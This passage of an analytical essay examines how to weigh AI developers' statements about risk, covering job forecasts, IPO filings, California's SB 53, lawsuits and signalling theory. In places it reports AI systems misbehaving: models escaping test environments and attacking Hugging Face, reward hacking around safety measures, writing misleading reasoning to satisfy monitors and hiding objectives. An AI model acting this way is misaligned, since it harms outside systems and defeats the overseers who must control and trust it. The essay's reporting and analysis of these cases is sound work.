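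Amodei's May 2025 forecast was for one to five years out, a window running from May 2026 to May 2030. By November 2026 only six months of it had passed, so the forecast could still come true, though unemployment would have to rise very quickly. Altman's admission was about timing, and the data fully support it.

The employment figures explain Suleyman's change of view less well. There were no mass layoffs in February, when he predicted that AI would automate white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, and there were still none in June. Nothing in the figures for those four months should have changed anyone's mind.

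People with no AI to sell were also becoming less worried. Tech Brew reports that in surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI to reduce their headcount fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 24% that December. By May 2026 it was 20%. Most of that fall came before the poll and the attacks that Lehane was reacting to, so disappointment with the technology probably explains a good part of the new mood.

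### Backlash, or the stock market

MIT economist David Autor offered two explanations, which 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026) relays from the Wall Street Journal. The executives may have noticed that the labour market wasn't collapsing. They may also have realised that it is "simply bad business" (in Tech Brew's English version) to announce that a great new product will destroy the economy. He didn't choose between them, and both could be true.

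The timing fits fear of backlash quite well, at least at OpenAI. Altman first wrote that "jobs doomerism is likely long-term wrong" around the start of May, about two weeks after his colleague Lehane's appeal. By then the hostility was obvious. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that 77% of technology founders wanted America to speed up AI innovation as much as possible, compared with about half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats.

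Plans to sell shares may also explain the softer talk. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) pointed out that it came just before OpenAI and Anthropic were due to go public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed its draft papers. Inside Retail reports that OpenAI followed a week later and hoped for a valuation of around $1 trillion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

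The story that the companies' bankers had asked for milder language comes from a guess by the computer scientist Cal Newport. In *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?* (2026), he warned his podcast listeners that he was about to get "more speculative", then said he thought the companies were hearing from "Wall Street types" who wanted them to stop. He named no banker and cited no source. *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (The State of AI, 2026), published on a marketing website, cites him as having reported the story. Such conversations may have taken place, but his guess is not evidence of them.

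The planned listings can't explain what Huang or Suleyman said, because Nvidia and Microsoft have been public companies for decades. They don't explain Amodei's statements well either, since he repeated his warning about lasting job loss in the same month that Anthropic filed its draft. Anthropic's October prospectus was also grim. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Nobody had toned the list down, though it shouldn't be read as pure candour, because lawyers insist on such lists.

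The listings may have mattered at OpenAI by adding to the fear of the public that Lehane had already expressed. New evidence is enough to explain most of the change in what the executives said about jobs, and fear of backlash helps explain why several of them changed their message so suddenly.

### Alarm about safety

The executives' warnings about safety grew louder even as they softened their words on jobs. If fear of the public or of investors had been the main influence, they should have become quieter about catastrophe too, since the man accused of attacking Altman's home was afraid of extinction rather than unemployment.

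In June, while filing for their IPOs, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned about AI systems that could design and train their successors with little human help. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought this plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI predicted it by March 2028. Both raised the idea of an international arrangement to slow the whole industry down. Anthropic's version required that no competitor use the slowdown to get ahead, a condition few people expected anyone to meet soon. Gary Marcus, who had sat beside Altman at the 2023 Senate hearing, called this talk "pre-IPO marketing".

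The theory therefore had to use the same share sales to explain why executives were both calmer about jobs and more frightened about safety. That is possible if investors want a product the public will tolerate and a company that looks responsible. But the theory is hard to test, because it would have fitted just as well if the executives had played up the job losses and played down the danger.

The events developers were seeing better explain their change in tone. Unemployment had stayed low, but in the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both developers paused some testing. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios'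 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said it did not need a pause on its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By September OpenAI was preparing a broad release of Astra, with its strongest cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

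Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that he denied they were a "marketing stunt". His denial is easier to believe because he gave up his job to write the posts.

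Some people still at Anthropic agreed with him. Its head of alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, put the chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Amodei warned that month that, within six to twelve months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

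Axios' *The AI twilight zone* describes the kind of political reaction that promoters usually dread. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu revived his proposal for a bipartisan "kill switch". Even Ted Cruz, a Republican who had mostly talked about beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails.

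Anthropic was about ten weeks from selling its shares, which was the time to drop its warnings if they were mainly a sales technique. But the prospectus repeated them, and on the day trading began Amodei promised that neither business nor political pressure would set the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). That promise required no immediate sacrifice. Still, repeating the warnings while senators were calling for a ban is some evidence that he means them.

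### What employees told Axios

Five days after the listing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates inside both companies. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain.

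The sources described two technical problems. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, but more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning models write out before answering, but the most advanced models sometimes left this reasoning out or wrote a misleading version that would satisfy a human monitor.

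Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first, and some thought their bosses no longer understood how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

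Two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but the companies employ thousands of people, and the worried ones have the most reason to call a reporter. "Many employees" could mean a majority or a vocal tenth. None of the sources is named, so readers can't tell how many had worked with the models in question. But their accounts agree with what named colleagues had already said in public, and neither company denied them.

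### The four conditions

On present evidence, nothing in these two years meets all four conditions for strategic understatement. On jobs, Lehane provided evidence of the fear of a reaction, but there is no sign that Altman or Suleyman privately still expected the losses they had stopped predicting. Cunningham's complaint could become a case of strategic understatement if someone produced a study of job losses that OpenAI had finished but withheld, along with a message explaining why.

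The employees' account is the most serious because it describes private beliefs more alarming than some of the companies' official statements. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. If its executives already believed that this was happening, "might" was too mild. But in September its alignment lead had written on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and a company trying to hide that opinion would not have let him post it.

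The complaint that executives are out of touch also weakens the charge, because it implies that they don't share their researchers' fears. That would make them sincere, though reckless. The court in the cigarette trial faced the same difficulty and resolved it by relying on memos and testimony about what particular executives had been told. No comparable documents about the unreleased models have become public.

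## Laws, audits and lawsuits that bear on AI risk statements

The US government didn't win its judgment against the cigarette companies until 2006, and it had to use a law written for organised crime. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, already bans AI developers from misleading people about catastrophic risks, and older laws cover some of what they tell investors and customers. Whether a false statement carries a penalty therefore depends on its subject and audience.

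| Statement | Penalty if it is false or misleading | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| A public claim about catastrophic risk from a developer's own models | SB 53: up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | California's Attorney General |
| A safety assurance to customers and the public in California | Unfair competition law: court orders and civil penalties | Mainly the Attorney General |
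| The risk section of a share prospectus | Securities Act of 1933: compensation for buyers who lose money | Investors and the financial regulator |
| An answer to a formal request from the European Commission | EU AI Act: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission |
| A forecast about jobs in an interview | Usually none | Nobody, unless it misleads investors or customers |

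### What SB 53 covers

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Unemployment and teenage depression fall outside the definition, so a developer can mislead people about them without breaking this law.

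The ban covers "materially false or misleading" statements, so a true statement can violate it if it misleads. It applies to alarming statements as well as reassuring ones, so a developer that invented a catastrophic danger to impress investors would also be breaking the law.

Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer must meet both conditions, so sincerity alone is not a defence, although it would be one against a charge of strategic understatement. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that their bosses no longer understood how severe the risks were. An executive who doesn't understand the risks could call a model safe in good faith and still lose in court, because it may not be reasonable to give that assurance without finding out what the researchers think.

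Legislators amended the bill to add this exception and to cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of its revenue. But the fine applies to each violation, and Meta's penalty in New Mexico showed how quickly violations can add up. The ban on misleading statements about risk also covers companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less, but the law sets no fine for them.

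Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. They must follow it and publish their reasons within 30 days of any material change. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results. They may black out trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full version for five years. The requirement to keep full versions may be one of the more useful rules, given that cigarette companies have a history of destroying documents.

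The rules are weakest for models that a company uses only internally, the ones that worried the employees who spoke to Axios. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from this internal use, normally every three months. Another analysis, for the California Legislature, shows that lawmakers excluded these assessments from the public disclosure rules, so only state officials can compare what a company says in public with what it has told them.

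California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act set a limit of 72 hours when both laws were still bills, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Under California's definition, losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

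SB 53 also forbids developers to punish employees who report a serious danger, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and only if they report to a manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority. It does not protect people for talking to a reporter, as those who spoke to Axios did.

A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk altogether. That seems right about interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. It is less of a problem for the frameworks and risk summaries, because large developers have to publish them.

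### California's case against OpenAI

California's first big case about AI safety assurances doesn't seem to depend on SB 53. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over what Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes as deceptive safety claims. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Those laws don't have SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which the Hugging Face attack fell far short of.

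Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July, hundreds of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI has since told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

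If these allegations are true, the assurances were wrong, but the complaint is ambiguous about whether OpenAI knew that. Bonta says the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If staff ignored the signs and the company kept reassuring people, this could be a case of strategic understatement, but if staff only missed them, OpenAI was careless and its spokespeople may have believed what they said.

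Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. By his account, then, even a prosecutor with legal powers is having trouble finding out what happened.

### Why disclosure isn't enough

California had already received advice about this problem. In September 2024, the month he vetoed the stricter bill SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts to study AI policy. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) drew on the history of tobacco, oil and the internet.

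They argue from the history of tobacco that a company can distort public understanding for decades if it knows more about a danger than anyone else and controls the release of its own research. A disclosure rule may not fix this. From 1966, American cigarette packets had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", which was far milder than what the companies knew. The companies had lobbied for that single line and against a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones.

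The oil companies' own simulations had predicted damage from climate change. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment of such work could have helped governments act sooner. They advise a "trust but verify" approach that uses the industry's expertise but has outsiders check its safety claims. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers and outside testers, who can reveal what a company's own disclosures leave out.

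Bommasani and colleagues add that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco and oil companies, and that many AI companies had already published safety frameworks.

The tobacco comparison understates how hard it is to check AI developers' statements. Doll and Hill could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, but outsiders can't test a model OpenAI hasn't released unless OpenAI gives them access. SB 53 doesn't provide that access. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved, but it doesn't require them to hire any.

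### The auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (SpaceX's AI business). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

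Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply and can be sued for serious mistakes in applying them.

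It isn't publicly clear what the AI auditors may see. If they only read a company's finished safety reports, they can check whether it followed its own procedures. But to judge whether Bonta is right about OpenAI, an auditor would have needed the logs of the July tests and the messages staff sent when the first warning signs appeared. To judge the employees' fears about unreleased models, an auditor would have to test those models. If auditors report only to the board and can't publish what they find, the public will learn that an audit took place but not whether the company's statements were true.

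Anthropic has gone somewhat further, at least in writing. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, reads its prospectus as accepting evaluators who work inside the company, though he says Anthropic won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

### Warnings in a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks to the investment in a registration statement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company if this document contains an important false statement or is misleading because it leaves out a fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The government doesn't vouch for the contents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

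These rules push companies to disclose more risks, because investors may sue over a risk that a company left out, but hardly anyone sues over a warning about something that never happened. We can therefore learn little from the fact that Anthropic spent about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 on risks, as counted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

The parts of a risk statement that describe what has already happened are more informative, because a company can face legal action for presenting a past event as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a lawsuit alleging that Facebook warned someone might misuse its users' data when it knew someone already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the issue.

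The wording of Anthropic's SEC filing looks like the work of lawyers who know that case. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The filing also says that Anthropic's most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Nolan adds that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that Anthropic expects this may make their behaviour harder to measure. These admissions are damaging to the company and more specific than most of what executives say in interviews.

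Anthropic's prospectus describes the risk of human extinction more mildly than Amodei, the company's chief executive, does. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. The prospectus says that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and elsewhere about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build advanced AI without appropriate safeguards. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions this danger briefly and only in the passive voice, and that it plays the danger down "quite a lot".

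He has a point, because someone who thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster has more than a concern, and the sentence leaves out whose concern it is. But this is poor evidence of concealment, since any investor could look up Amodei's estimate. The estimate is also less precise than it looks. Another account, in the nonprofits' lawsuit described below, is that he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which needn't mean extinction.

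A prospectus is also written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second document for the public. The warnings didn't put investors off. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price. Buyers may have heard the warnings before, or assumed that lawyers put such warnings in every prospectus.

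OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare. It filed privately for an IPO in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By September it had ruled out selling shares in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

### When warnings become evidence

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

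Like Bonta, the nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are using the unfair competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups name five such practices, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response. The groups will have to persuade a judge that this work is unlawful now, which is harder than showing that it is dangerous.

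Bonta accuses OpenAI of false reassurance, while the nonprofits argue that the companies' warnings are true. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They quote Amodei's 25% estimate and Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world. They also quote an amended prospectus, filed two days earlier, in which Anthropic admitted that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. This admission gave the nonprofits material for their suit, but omitting it might have exposed Anthropic to a suit from investors.

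This could make executives more guarded, but saying little doesn't seem to offer much protection. Zuckerberg dismissed talk of catastrophe for years, but the nonprofits still sued Meta. They quote a later statement in which he acknowledged "safety concerns" and the need to keep humanity in control of superintelligence.

A cautious lawyer who read the two November complaints would probably tell a chief executive to avoid both reassurances and warnings and say only what the law requires. If executives followed that advice, developers would still publish frameworks under SB 53 and risk sections under the securities rules, but the public would lose the interviews in which executives have given their own estimates of how likely a disaster is.

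## How to read an AI developer's risk statement

Executives may eventually take that advice. For now they still talk about risk in interviews, essays and speeches, and readers have to decide how much to believe. Three rules are common:

- Discount a developer's warnings as hype.
- Treat them as a minimum, because promoters usually understate harm.
- Judge each statement by what its speaker stood to gain from that audience at that time.

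### The case against each rule

It makes sense to discount a company's warning if the company gains from it and would have given it even if the danger were small. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode argues that AI executives want to make their software look more capable than it is, and to scare lawmakers into passing rules the companies get to write. A critic quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* called the 2023 statement on extinction "self-serving hype". These critics may be right about the motive, but a motive for warning people doesn't show that the danger is small.

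The Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 accident study is the most awkward case for this rule. The commission needed Congress to insure reactors, and the study's alarming figures were useful for that purpose. But a reader who dismissed them for that reason would have ignored the best public estimate available. An unfinished revision in 1964–65 produced much higher figures.

In 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a model called Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to a group of technology and security companies so that they could fix the flaws first. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, acknowledges that sceptics could call this a publicity stunt, since it would excite customers. But the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and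 confirmed that it could carry out attacks with several stages. Anthropic's claim therefore had outside support, although the linguist Emily Bender has described the industry's warnings as "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to UW Tech Policy Lab.

Treating promoters' warnings as a minimum estimate of harm assumes that promoters fear a backlash more than they want attention. This rule worked well for cigarettes, since anyone who assumed in 1963 that smoking was worse than R.J. Reynolds admitted was right. But nobody knows how often promoters understate harm, and the Asilomar case shows that the rule can fail badly. Someone who took the genetic engineers' 1974 warning as a minimum would have expected accidents even worse than the scientists feared, but the accidents they feared never happened.

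The rule has another drawback with AI, because most warnings about AI are also claims about how capable it is. An essay from LPE Project criticizes even politicians who distrust the industry, such as Bernie Sanders, for accepting its claim that AI is about to transform everything. The essay predicts that a crisis will come from people who overestimate the technology.

To judge a statement by the speaker's interest, a reader has to know who the audience was and what the speaker wanted from it. The 1955 hearings on automation are the hardest case for this approach. Industrialists wanted the public to accept automatic machinery, and Walter Reuther wanted a guaranteed wage for his members. A reader who discounted everyone with a stake would have learned almost nothing, even though the industrialists were right about total employment. It was better to look at the speakers' reasons, since anyone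 could check, for example, whether television sets had created work for repairmen. A speaker's interest therefore matters most when the audience has to take the speaker's word.

Exposing a motive can also backfire. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller who steers buyers towards the products that earn her the most. If buyers learn how profitable each product is, she may disclose less about the products themselves, and the buyers can end up worse off. Likewise, executives may stop giving warnings if people answer every one with "you're just selling something".

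Even so, the third rule is the best of the three, because only it allows for a speaker who exaggerates to investors and reassures voters in the same week.

### Why cheap talk can still inform

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it at the time. Most forecasts by executives are cheap talk. In the classic analysis, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a speaker knows more than the listener, who hears the speaker's statement and then makes a decision that affects them both. The paper shows that the speaker can believably report only a rough range, which can be narrower when the two want more similar things.

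As a simple numerical example, suppose that a harm can have any size from 0 to 100, with every size equally likely. Only the promoter knows the size. The public will react as strongly as it thinks the harm deserves. The promoter wants a reaction 10 points weaker than the harm deserves, and dislikes missing this target in either direction.

If the public believed exact figures, the promoter would take 10 points off every one. The public would expect this, so exact figures would soon mean nothing. But the promoter can still say "below 70" or "above 70" and be believed. The public reacts to "below 70" as if the harm were 35, the middle of that range, and to "above 70" as if it were 85. If the harm is exactly 70, the promoter wants the public to react as if it were 60. Since 60 is equally far from 35 and 85, the promoter has no reason to prefer either statement. If the harm is 90, the promoter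 wants a reaction of 80 and does better by admitting that the harm is above 70.

A promoter who wanted a reaction only 2 points weaker could use up to five ranges, but one who wanted it 25 points weaker could say nothing believable. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but talk conveys nothing if their interests are directly opposed.

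The model assumes that the speaker knows more than the listener. That is true when an AI executive describes what an unreleased system can do, but much less true when the executive forecasts unemployment, which depends on how employers and customers behave.

### When silence is bad news

The theory changes if the audience can check what a speaker discloses. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied sellers who could withhold information but couldn't falsify it. Suppose ten developers test their models for the same danger and score them from 1 (safest) to 10. Nobody has to publish, but outsiders can verify any published score. The developer with a 1 publishes it. Readers now assume that the silent developers average 6, so the one with a 2 publishes too, then the one with a 3, and so on. In the end only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and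 readers can infer its score from its silence.

Readers can't infer from a developer's silence that it is hiding a bad result unless they know it has a result. A company that never ran the test looks the same as one that ran it and disliked the answer. Outsiders can't tell which is true of OpenAI's economic research, because former staff complained that the company was reluctant to publish but nobody has identified a finished study that it withheld. The inference also fails if a developer has other reasons not to publish, such as protecting trade secrets or avoiding a lawsuit.

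Companies have a reason to keep readers uncertain about risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report a possible design fault by email, because an opposing lawyer may later find the message. A company that follows such advice will have less to disclose. Readers can infer more from a developer's silence when the law requires developers to assess risks and keep the results, because they know that a result exists.

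Partial disclosure can also mislead. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a salesman who shows a customer a chart of the projected lifetime cost of one furnace. The chart may be accurate, but a sensible customer asks what the other charts look like. Likewise, when a developer publishes a model's results on four safety tests, a sensible reader asks about the results of any other tests.

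### What a statement costs the speaker

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where lying is impossible. Most of what AI developers publish about risk falls somewhere in between. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies a speaker who uses both cheap talk and a channel where misreporting is penalized. A chief executive who gives interviews while the company files a prospectus is in much the same position, and readers can compare the interviews with the prospectus.

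People often give extra credit to a statement against interest, meaning one that seems to hurt the speaker. It deserves that credit only if the harm is real, because the prospect of harm discourages people from saying things they don't believe. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to say that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Amodei risked much less when he suggested a 3% "token tax" on AI companies. If he thought Congress had a 1% chance of adopting it, the expected cost to Anthropic was 0.03% of the revenue that would be taxed.

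### How far to change your mind

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a statement should change their estimate of a risk. They have to guess how likely the promoter would be to make the statement if the harm were real, and how likely if it weren't.

Imagine 1,000 technologies, of which 200 will do severe harm. Someone who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance of severe harm at 20%. Suppose promoters issue a reassurance for 80% of the harmful technologies and 95% of the others. After hearing a reassurance, the chance is

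0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.16 ÷ 0.92, or about 17%.

| What the promoter does | Harmful technologies (of 200) | Other technologies (of 800) | Chance of severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures people | 160 | 760 | 17% |
| Declines to reassure them | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Warns them, with little to gain if the harm is absent | 100 | 160 | 38% |
| Warns them, with something to gain either way | 100 | 360 | 22% |

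(A promoter can reassure one audience and warn another, so the rows for reassurance and warning overlap.)

The reassurance barely changes the estimate, because nearly every promoter offers one. For the same reason, a refusal to offer one raises the estimate much more. In the third row, promoters of harmless technologies seldom give warnings, so a warning almost doubles the estimate. In the last row, promoters also gain by warning about harmless technologies, perhaps because it attracts investors, so they warn 45% of the time instead of 20%. The warning then adds only about two points. Critics who call warnings hype are right that such a warning is weak evidence, but they would be wrong to conclude that the risk is below the starting estimate of 20%, since even this warning is slightly more likely when the harm is real.

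All of these rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but the example shows why evidence from outside the company is worth looking for. Suppose an independent laboratory has a test that flags 80% of harmful technologies and 10% of harmless ones. If it flags the technology after the self-interested warning, the chance of severe harm rises from 22% to 69%. For a reader who didn't know what the promoter had said, it would rise from 20% to 67%, so nearly all of the increase comes from the test.

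More voices don't necessarily help. Five executives who warn of the same danger for the same commercial reason provide little more evidence than one.

### Are AI developers like cigarette companies?

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) used the history of tobacco and oil to predict how people in the AI industry would behave. He thought people whose careers and share options depended on AI would find it very difficult to accept that it might be unsafe, and could not be counted on to support regulation. Two years later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. In June 2026 Amodei asked the government to require outside tests of the most powerful models and to have the power to block their release. So Yampolskiy was wrong about what some of the most prominent people in the industry would admit, although they continued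 to build AI.

Casper and colleagues make a narrower comparison, focusing on people who say that governments need more evidence before they regulate AI. They argue that companies used such demands to "deny and delay" in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote three calls for caution about acting on weak evidence, with the names removed, and invite readers to guess who made each one. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one is from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024.

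The similarity between the quotations proves little, because "We need more evidence" is a good answer when the evidence is weak but not when it is strong. The Surgeon General had already reported on smoking when the doctor testified in 1965. In 2024, no AI model had caused the kind of mass casualties that the Californian bill's supporters feared.

Many of the people Casper and colleagues quote also had no AI product to sell, including California's governor and the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper warns against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one group. One article that called for evidence-based policy had seventeen authors, and Casper and colleagues found that five, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had undisclosed company ties. That is a fair criticism of the article, but its first author, Rishi Bommasani, was also first author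 of the 2025 California report that used the history of tobacco to argue for outside checks on AI companies.

Kayser-Bril rejects the comparison with cigarette companies more completely. Those companies responded to evidence of harm by casting doubt on it, while the AI industry, in his view, floods public debate with talk of possible future risks. He is right that the two industries say different things, but that doesn't make AI developers' other statements more reliable. A company can exaggerate a distant danger while playing down one its customers face now.

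The two industries are most alike in their control over the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot called Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause. Such a report would have helped other researchers, but Microsoft had no commercial reason to write one.

Casper and colleagues also distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with their systems from rules that govern how developers work, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. This distinction helps in reading any call for more evidence. Thin evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule sooner, because reports produce evidence. Casper and colleagues think such rules would burden developers little. The paperwork would be light,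 but they acknowledge that the documents might later lead to stricter rules or help someone win a lawsuit.

A reader can ask whether a developer that wants more evidence also supports the rules that would produce it. The cigarette companies called for research for forty years but mostly paid for research into other subjects. Anthropic does better on this test because it supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

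### Five questions, and two statements about jobs

The theory and the history suggest five questions to ask about a developer's statement:

1. Who was the audience?
2. What did the speaker stand to gain or lose with that audience at the time?
3. Does the company's conduct match the words?
4. Do insiders and outside tests agree?
5. If the speaker later changed the message, what prompted the change?

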